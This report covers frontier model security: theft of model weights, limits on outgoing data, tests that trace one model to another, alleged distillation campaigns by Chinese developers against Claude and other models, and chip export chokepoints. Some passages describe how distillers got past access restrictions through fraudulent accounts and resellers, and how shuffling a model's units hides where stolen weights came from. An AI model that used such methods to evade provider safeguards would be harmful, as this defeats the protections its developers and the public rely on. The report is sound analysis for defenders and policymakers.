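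Outsiders have broken into both companies without, as far as anyone has disclosed, reaching the weights. The Indian Express describes three intrusions:

- In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. The company says the hacker saw only message channels open to all its staff.
- In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the company's main code repository. OpenAI says that the repository does not contain model weights.
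- In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had reached Anthropic message channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

Two consultants to the US government, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, gave a vaguer account to TIME's *Exclusive Report* in April 2025. They said they had learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. They identified neither the company nor the property, so it is unclear whether weights were stolen.

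Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known, and none by a foreign state has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that no state has stolen them. A state that had copied a leading model would want to use it secretly, and the owner might never find out or might choose not to disclose the theft. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The small number of known thefts does suggest that thieves don't often publish stolen frontier models, since users would probably recognise them, as they did with Miqu.

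### Making a copy slow to remove

Model weights are very large files, so they take longer to steal than passwords or design documents, which can be copied in a second. The owner can slow a theft further by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

The trillion-parameter model above takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second would send it in 8,000 seconds. If the owner limits outgoing data to one megabyte (a million bytes) a second, sending the same file takes a million seconds. A cautious thief might use only a hundredth of that limit to stay hidden among ordinary traffic.

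| Speed available to the thief | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years |

After three years the model would be obsolete. A thief could halve each of these times by first compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

Ordinary customers may not notice such a limit, because text takes up little data. Models write in tokens, which are fragments of words averaging about four bytes each in English. One megabyte a second can therefore carry 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 people each receiving 50. A service with a million people reading at once would need 200 megabytes a second, and an intruder could copy out a terabyte at that speed in under an hour and a half. The operator could divide its servers into 200 groups,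 each limited to one megabyte a second. An intruder in one group would then need 11.6 days again, but an intruder who controlled all 200 could copy a different piece of the file from each at the same time.

This arithmetic may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about limits on output. Some called them extremely useful and said they need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and harmful to it. Developers also have to move whole models between data centres, so they need an approved route exempt from the limit, and a thief will look for that route.

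Some companies limit outgoing connections. OpenAI blocks internet connections from its systems by default to protect its weights and allows them only with specific approval, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 *Financial Times* report. Anthropic announced limits on the rate of outgoing data in May 2025, when it tightened security for the release of Claude Opus 4. RAND puts limits enforced by hardware at level 4, because an intruder who has taken over the software could switch off a limit enforced only by software.

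A limit slows a theft, which helps only if someone is watching for it. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. The limit also doesn't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a memory card, so RAND's higher security levels ban personal devices near the servers and, at level 5, require supervision of everyone who enters.

RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing is promising. With this technology, the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of its own hardware, so a thief who copied the weights from storage or ordinary memory would get only encrypted data. The technology was not ready for protecting weights when RAND wrote in mid-2024.

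### Testing whether one model comes from another

An owner who missed the theft might still recognise the stolen model later, if they can compare the suspect weights with their own. Developers set a model's weights to random numbers before training, and two models that start from different numbers end up with different weights even if they learn from the same text. A copy keeps traces of the original's starting weights through a good deal of further training.

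The simplest comparison treats each set of weights as a long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists are identical apart from scale and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two lists of *n* random numbers centred on zero typically have a similarity of about 1/√*n* in size. One block of weights in a large model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, so chance alone would give about 0.0002.

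If a thief trains the stolen model further, and the total change is *r* times as large as the original weights and points in an unrelated direction, the similarity to the original becomes 1/√(1 + *r*²). The similarity is 0.995 if the change is a tenth as large as the weights, 0.71 if it is equally large, and about 0.1 if it is ten times as large, which is still roughly 400 times the chance value. Real weights do not behave as simply as random numbers, but the example shows why ordinary further training does not easily hide where a model came from.

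Deliberate disguise works better against this simple test. Someone can shuffle the thousands of internal units in a layer, moving their connections with them, without changing the model's answers. The weights then no longer line up with those of the original model, and the similarity falls to about zero.

Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford turned this property of the units into a test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They made copies of one model with its units shuffled, then compared the original and each copy with a second model. If the two models are unrelated, the real order of units should match no better than a shuffled one, so it would outscore all of 99 shuffled copies by luck only once in 100 times. The researchers applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including models that had gone through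 long further training.

They designed another test for cases where a suspect may have disguised the weights. It feeds the same text to both models, pairs units from one model with units that respond alike in the other, and checks whether two parts of a layer give the same pairing. In unrelated models, the pairings would match only by chance. The test still worked when the researchers retrained single layers from scratch, and it showed which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 model had gone into a smaller successor. It does not give an exact probability of error, which could matter in court.

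All these tests require both sets of weights. A thief who runs the model in secret will not hand them over, and a company that sells only the model's outputs need not publish its weights. An investigator who has only the outputs can look for shared mistakes or unusual patterns, but a model trained on another model's outputs may show the same patterns without anyone having stolen weights.

To help identify leaked weights, an owner can hide a recognisable pattern, called a watermark, in them before sending them out. If each recipient gets a different pattern, the watermark also shows whose copy leaked. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral file carried a watermark. A watermark doesn't stop a leak, but it may make an authorised holder more careful.

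### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A dispute in 2025 showed how much the choice of test matters. At the end of June, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, which Alibaba had published in 2024.

HonestAGI compared how widely the two models' weights were spread, rather than comparing individual weights. It measured this spread for each type of attention block in every layer, then compared how the values rose and fell from the first layer to the last. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, where 1 would be a perfect match.

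A correlation of 0.927 does not by itself prove that two models share an origin, because each comparison rests on only a few dozen values and unrelated models can also correlate strongly. If the spread of the weights tends to grow with depth in any model of a certain design, two such models will match closely, just as the heights of two unrelated children do when measured every birthday. Interpreting the score would require knowing how often models with similar designs but separate origins score as high. An advantage of the method is that shuffling the units within a block does not change the spread of its weights.

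Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the claim, saying it had not built the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then posted an account of copying inside the team, but gave no proof that outsiders could check. The correlation was a good reason to investigate further, but it was not enough to establish where the weights came from.

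### Breaking the terms of an open model

Even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei would not have stolen the model as a hacker would, because Alibaba had published Qwen 2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter the model and sell the result. Those who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. A company that removed the notices and presented the model as its own work would break these terms, making it an unlicensed actor. It would gain a head start in training and perhaps an undeserved reputation.

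Other licences have stricter terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires anyone who distributes a model built on it to put "Llama 3" at the start of the new model's name, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it was released need separate permission from Meta. The owner of an open model can seldom see who has downloaded it or what they built, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Enforcement therefore depends largely on someone noticing that two models are similar and on the accused caring about their reputation.

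Both conditions were met in 2024, when a small team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Users pointed out that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest. The Chinese developers found that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo strips, and that it made the same mistakes as their own model. They had scanned and labelled those characters themselves and not published the data. Two team members apologised, and the team withdrew Llama3-V.

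## How are a model's abilities copied through ordinary access?

In distillation, a company sends a model questions, as any customer would, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

Distillation is standard and often permitted. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and the MIT licence on a model such as GLM-5.2 does not stop others from training on the model's answers. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell access on terms that restrict customers from using the answers to train competing models. The US government makes a similar distinction. In July 2026, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, praised "legitimate AI distillation" in the same week that the administration accused a Chinese company of using the technique to copy an American model,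 according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### What the student learns from the teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more, and then picks one. In the basic form of distillation, the student computes its own probabilities for the same passage, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

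L = −Σ p(t) log q(t)

Here p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose the passage is "Take the tablet with". The teacher gives a 60% probability to "food" as the next word, 30% to "water" and 10% to "milk", while the student gives 40%, 40% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.99, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher. Training adjusts the student to reduce this loss at millions of positions in many texts.

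Customers of a commercial model usually see only its text, so the student has one chosen token to learn from at each position. The loss becomes −log q(t) for that token alone. If the teacher happened to write "milk", training pushes the student towards "milk", although the teacher thought it the least likely of the three. Over many answers the errors average out, because the teacher writes "milk" only one time in ten. But learning from text takes more data. Estimating a 10% probability to within about three percentage points takes roughly 100 samples, whereas a teacher that reveals its probabilities gives the exact figure at once. (In practice nobody asks the same question 100 times, since the student also learns from similar passages elsewhere.)

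Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially useful for training a student model. If the student is trained only on a final answer such as "42", it has one or two tokens to imitate and no example of the method. A worked solution of 2,000 tokens gives it 2,000 examples of which token to produce next, including the places where the teacher model checked a result and went back. Some providers therefore hide the full reasoning and show customers only a summary.

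The teacher model can also score several answers that the student model writes. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The student trains on its own text, and the teacher supplies only the scores.

When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its R1 model in January 2025, it measured how much a smaller model gains from training on R1's answers. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on those answers and another by reinforcement learning without a teacher. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first copy scored about 73% and the second 47%. R1 itself scored about 80%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, so a company that sees only finished answers would probably gain less.

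A few thousand answers can be enough to start copying a model's abilities. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. They also warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs.

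### What the American companies reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they made over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly reached it through services that resell access.

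The three campaigns had different aims. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning and grade answers, while Moonshot concentrated on coding and using software tools, and MiniMax on coding by AI agents. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February.

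| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
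| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

These counts are a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but customers got Claude's answers whether or not Moonshot's model learned from them.

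The relayed requests also exposed the customers. Anthropic considers one of them probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That customer uploaded surveillance records of a single person, believing that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing them.

OpenAI had made its own accusation in a 12 February memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. It said people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*. Google's threat-intelligence group reported similar attempts against its Gemini models that month and said such attempts had increased over the previous year, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation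 Campaigns*.

Three competitors reported similar conduct, so Anthropic is unlikely to have imagined it. But all three have a commercial interest in the matter, and Anthropic has long argued for chip controls, which it says its findings support. Outsiders also cannot inspect the logs to check the reports.

### The US government's accusations and the replies

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, which Kratsios signed. It accuses foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, but Defense One (2026) notes that it names no company. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to share information with American developers, work out good defensive practice with them, and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable.

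Three months later, on 22 July, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released six days earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot would have had a fairly short time to do this, because Fable was new in June and the government's licence letter made it unavailable for more than two weeks that month. But MiniMax had needed only a day to switch to a new model, and a few weeks would be long enough to collect a useful set of answers for the last stage of training.

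In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies accuse the companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying officials ordered them.

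Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's records, so their agreement with Anthropic may not be entirely independent confirmation.

None of the six accused answered requests for comment on the advisory, but a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. CSET's translation *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* shows that China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the charge against Moonshot, while describing distillation as common in both countries. These two statements are compatible if the ministry meant that Chinese companies distil only where they are allowed to.

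Chinese officials took a slightly different position in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American counterparts they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitments. Official Chinese policy encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but the government documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

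### How providers recognise a campaign

A single request reveals little about its sender's purpose, since a student, a bank or a competitor could all ask for a careful data analysis. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts. Its February report describes large volumes of requests in a few subjects, highly repetitive wording, and topics that are most valuable for training. To find these patterns, the company has trained classifiers, models that sort traffic into likely types.

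Anthropic also looks for signs that accounts are linked. DeepSeek's accounts used the same payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic compared network addresses and technical details of the requests with public information to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts. Some details matched the profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted that company's published product plans. Other providers had seen some of the same actors on their own systems.

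Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", but that is a judgement, and it publishes no error rates. Error rates matter because distillers are rare among customers. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to distillation campaigns. A test that catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 23,750 distillation accounts and almost 50,000 ordinary ones. Links between accounts reduce this problem, because hundreds of accounts that pay and act together are much less likely to be innocent than a single account that sends repetitive requests.

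A provider's response to a flagged account should therefore depend on how sure it is. Anthropic blocks the requests and bans the accounts when it is confident. When it sees weaker signs, such as apparent resale or access from China, it can require customers to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Honest customers can pass this check with some inconvenience.

The September advisory also suggests subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. In the invented example, two-thirds of the people who got worse answers would be ordinary customers, and they would have no way to find out or appeal.

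Defences that apply to everyone don't require identifying anyone, but they also burden honest customers. Claude's reasoning reaches developers in encrypted form, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a new restriction meant to keep it hidden. On the newest models, if a developer changes an earlier part of a conversation, Claude can no longer use the reasoning that followed it. Some legitimate programs made such changes, for example to shorten a long conversation. Their developers have to rewrite the software or let Claude continue without that reasoning, which can mean paying for significantly more tokens.

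Providers could also find campaigns sooner if they shared more information. They already share some technical indicators, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited this sharing, because coordination between competitors can attract regulators' attention. A campaign that one company blocks may move to another company. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to learn cybersecurity skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a rival's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards.

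### Evidence in the finished model

An investigator has to look for traces of the teacher in the student's output, because the student has its own weights and the weight comparisons that can identify a stolen model do not help. A model's introducing itself as Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of copying, since the internet is full of text in which chatbots do so. Rare, specific mistakes that both models make are better evidence, but two models can pick up the same mistake from the same web page.

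A watermark can show more exactly whether a model was trained on another model's output. For each token, the provider secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and makes its model slightly prefer one of them. Readers don't notice, but a model trained on enough of the text picks up the preference. Suppose a suspect model writes 10,000 tokens and 5,200 of them come from the preferred half. An unrelated model would average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so an excess of at least 200 would arise by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues trained models on watermarked text. They could detect this training with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

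Such a result would show that the teacher's text was in the student's training data, but not who collected it, because people post chatbots' answers online and a developer may gather them by accident. The method also requires the provider to have used a watermark before the answers were collected, and it would probably miss a teacher that had only graded the student's work. A provider's strongest case would combine a trace in the finished model with logs that connect the developer to the accounts. Anthropic has described the logs but has not published such a test on any of the accused companies' models.

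### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The volume of text sets some limits on the answer. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would total 16 billion tokens. A large model may be trained on 15 trillion tokens in pretraining, the long first stage that gives it its general knowledge of language and the world. The exchanges would be about 0.1% of that, and Alibaba's 151 million would be only about 1%.

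Distillation therefore cannot have supplied most of these models' training data. Its effect is likely to be greatest in post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to reason, write code and follow instructions. Post-training uses much less data, so a few billion tokens of good examples can make a large difference. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Chan expects blocking distillation to slow the releases between flagship models, and limits on rented chips to have a major effect on the pretraining of the flagships.

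Distillation also makes low training budgets look more impressive than they are. The September advisory criticizes DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for leaving out the cost of data from distillation. The answers would add little to that figure, since a billion tokens at $15 per million cost $15,000. The larger omission is what the American developers spent building a model that could write them. A distiller gets part of the benefit of that spending for the price of a subscription, or less if it uses a stolen card.

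No one has published a direct measurement of what the accused companies gained. Anthropic says its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use, but it gives no figures. Only a Chinese company could run a convincing test on its own model, which would involve training one copy on answers from American models and another on the best substitute the company could have made itself, then comparing the results.

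If distillation is as central as the agencies believe, Chinese releases should slow down when providers block it, which offers an indirect test. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct evidence so far that a Chinese company depended on answers from American models. But it comes from one anonymous person, and Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, that same month. The US rule on rented chips could delay GLM-5.5 further, which would make it harder to separate the two causes.

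The evidence suggests that distillation has helped Chinese companies improve their models faster and more cheaply, especially at reasoning and coding, but does not show that it is the main reason for their progress. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not establish how central it is to any particular company.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

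No US law forbids distillation as such, so a developer's liability depends on how it got the model's answers. A customer who accepts terms that forbid training a competing model and then trains one has broken a contract. The provider can close the account and sue, although collecting damages from a company in China would be difficult. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

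The alleged fraud is more serious. Anthropic says the services that resell access to Claude create accounts with false identities and use stolen payment cards and API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software). Using a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the purchase. According to Just Security, a charge of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may fit this conduct better than a charge of trade secret theft, but any charges against people in China would probably be hard to enforce.

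The law is less clear on whether the answers themselves can be stolen. Copyright is a poor fit because US law protects only works with a human author. Trade-secret law helps little more, since a provider can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to millions of people. The provider has a better argument that the hidden reasoning is secret, because it encrypts that reasoning. No court has settled whether a large collection of answers could count as a secret when no single answer does.

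Many people find the complaint hypocritical. American developers trained their models on text from the internet, often without permission and sometimes against websites' terms. They face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, responded to the February report by calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

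Just Security replies that scraping did not involve tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government has its own security interest. Authors did receive that settlement, so the point about courts is a good one. The contrast in conduct is weaker, because downloading pirated books is not obviously more respectable than opening a false account. The scraping objection does undermine any general principle that nobody may learn from another's work without permission, since American developers did not follow it themselves. But it does not excuse using stolen cards or forwarding customers' private data.

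Distillation raises a security concern regardless of who owns the answers. A student model gains Claude's abilities without Anthropic's restrictions on help with weapons or hacking. Anthropic says that in its experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects. If that is right, an American developer that distilled Claude without copying its safeguards would create a similar risk, with or without Anthropic's permission.

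Congress and the administration have considered penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. The bill would require the government to identify and publicly list the companies responsible, and to consider each for the Entity List. It would also let the president freeze their property. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the government came close to listing DeepSeek earlier in the year over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

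Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had added no company to the Entity List for distillation. A listing might not achieve much by itself. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic counted more than three million exchanges from Z.ai in the summer of 2026.

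## At which points in the chain can controls be applied?

The Entity List restricts shipments to a company such as Z.ai, but distillation requires no shipment. A control is effective only if it applies at a stage its target cannot avoid. Governments therefore look for chokepoints, stages that nearly all of a good must pass through and that few firms operate.

Officials can get to know three operators and visit them regularly, but not three thousand. Having few operators helps little, though, if buyers can go around them by using a substitute, a stockpile or a supplier in another country. The operator also has to be able to tell a controlled good from an uncontrolled one and know enough about the next buyer to know when to refuse a sale. Some government must also be able to punish the operator or cut off something it needs.

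Few stages meet all these conditions. The firms near the start of the chip chain are few and large, but they sell to other manufacturers and rarely learn who will use the finished chip. A reseller may know the user personally, but there are many resellers and a new one can open next week. (The mineral trade has a narrow stage in the middle, at the smelters, where buyers concentrate their checks.)

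| Stage | Operators | What they can identify | Whom they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography | ASML | Each machine | The factory that uses it |
| Foundries | TSMC, Samsung and Intel; SMIC in China | Manufacturing process and die size | The designer placing the order |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; CXMT starting in China | Type and quantity of memory | The buyer, sometimes a trader |
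| Packaging | TSMC and specialist firms | Contents of the finished chip | The designer, or whoever collects the chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and some cloud companies | Exact performance | Mostly server builders and distributors |
| Server building | A larger group, including Super Micro | Serial numbers | The first customer |
| Distribution and resale | Many firms, some very small | Model and label | Possibly only a shell company |
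| Data centres | Many sites, but fewer large ones | Installed servers and power use | Tenants or account holders |

### Machines and memory

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Export controls have kept all EUV machines out of China, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper from a Washington think tank. Chipmaking tools are also harder to smuggle than chips, which are small and produced by the million. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that the tools are built in small lots and are heavy and difficult to transport, install and maintain.

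A chipmaker without EUV machines can still use ASML's older machines to make chips with a 7-nanometre process, several generations behind the best. SMIC, China's leading foundry, bought enough of them for 85,000 wafers a month before the Dutch government restricted their export in 2023. It was short of other equipment, such as American tools for etching and inspection. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC got these tools from a Huawei factory and two other Chinese companies, which had bought them lawfully after saying they would make only less advanced chips. The tools were easy to identify, but their American makers could not in practice control where they went inside China.

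Some Applied Materials tools also reached SMIC, a Chinese customer, through South Korea, a US ally. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* counts 56 violations in the case. Applied Materials had reasoned that final assembly in South Korea made its machines non-American. BIS disagreed, and it had strong leverage because Applied Materials cannot run its business without permission to export.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Large AI models run poorly without it, and three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, September 2025) calls HBM the main limit on Chinese AI chip production. It forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will have just under 15% of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026. But it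 expects CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

HBM therefore meets most of the conditions for a chokepoint, but the United States gave buyers time to stock up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) announced the control on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. The press had reported the plan in August. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between announcement and enforcement. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues say that some HBM later entered China attached to nonworking chips, presumably so buyers could remove it.

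### From designers to resellers

Chip designers know exactly what their products can do, so a government can get reliable specifications from them. But they are also the companies best able to alter chips to fall below a legal limit. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia blew tiny electrical fuses on A100 chips to slow the links between them. CSIS reports that Nvidia sold the altered chips in China as the A800, which was legal at the time.

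Nvidia knows much less about users because it sells mainly through other companies, and a server builder usually knows only its own customer. If ten server builders each supply ten distributors, and each distributor supplies ten resellers, officials have 1,000 resellers to watch. The real numbers are uncertain, but reporters have found far more dealers in China alone than the number of people charged with smuggling chips. In November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) put that number at 17, from six investigations under the Trump administration.

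The number of places to watch falls again when buyers install chips in large groups, because several thousand chips need megawatts of electricity and a cooled building, which a landlord or power company will notice. This is one reason for licensing data centres that rent to Chinese companies and for proposals to check chips after installation. A buyer with only two servers, however, can avoid such sites.

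### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

Foundries make chips to other companies' designs. A designer that TSMC turns away has few alternatives outside China for an advanced chip, mainly Samsung and Intel. But a foundry may ship only dies, the bare pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, which another company then packages with HBM to make a working chip.

Huawei lost access to TSMC's advanced production in 2020, when the United States tightened its Entity List restrictions on the company. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then on the list. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, later took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die reportedly matched the one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments.

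Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company" in a letter quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). The matching die is strong evidence that Sophgo's order ended up with Huawei, but it does not show what Sophgo knew.

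Nobody has published an exact count of the dies. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. IFP's *The H20 Problem* gives a figure of over 3 million, but that includes all the dies TSMC made for Chinese AI companies, some of them lawfully.

Even the lowest estimate is very large. An Ascend 910C contains two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail during packaging, according to CSIS's industry sources. Two million dies would therefore make about 750,000 working chips, and 2.9 million would make about 1.1 million. The 910C reportedly has about 60% of an H100's performance when running a finished model, so the dies could do the same amount of this work as 450,000 to 650,000 H100s.

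Epoch AI estimates that the whole smuggling trade amounts to 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is on a similar scale. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI measures raw operations and the Ascend is much less suitable for training, but it suggests how much computing power one foundry customer may have supplied to Huawei.

SMIC could not easily have made that many dies itself. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, and CSIS's sources said that only about 16 on each SMIC wafer worked. At that yield, two million good dies would have taken 125,000 wafers, or more than six months of SMIC's entire 7-nanometre output at the early 2025 rate of 20,000 wafers a month.

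TSMC could hardly have overlooked an order that filled at least 25,000 wafers, but a foundry cannot tell from the size of an order who will use the chips. BIS accepts that a foundry may also have trouble telling this from the design. A contract can forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product.

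### What foundries now have to check

BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging company combine them.

In January 2025 BIS stopped relying on the customer's description. Its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* (2025), presumes that a processor die made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip. A foundry or packaging company needs a licence to send such a die anywhere in the world unless it can overcome that presumption. BIS based the rule on facts that companies could verify, since a foundry knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

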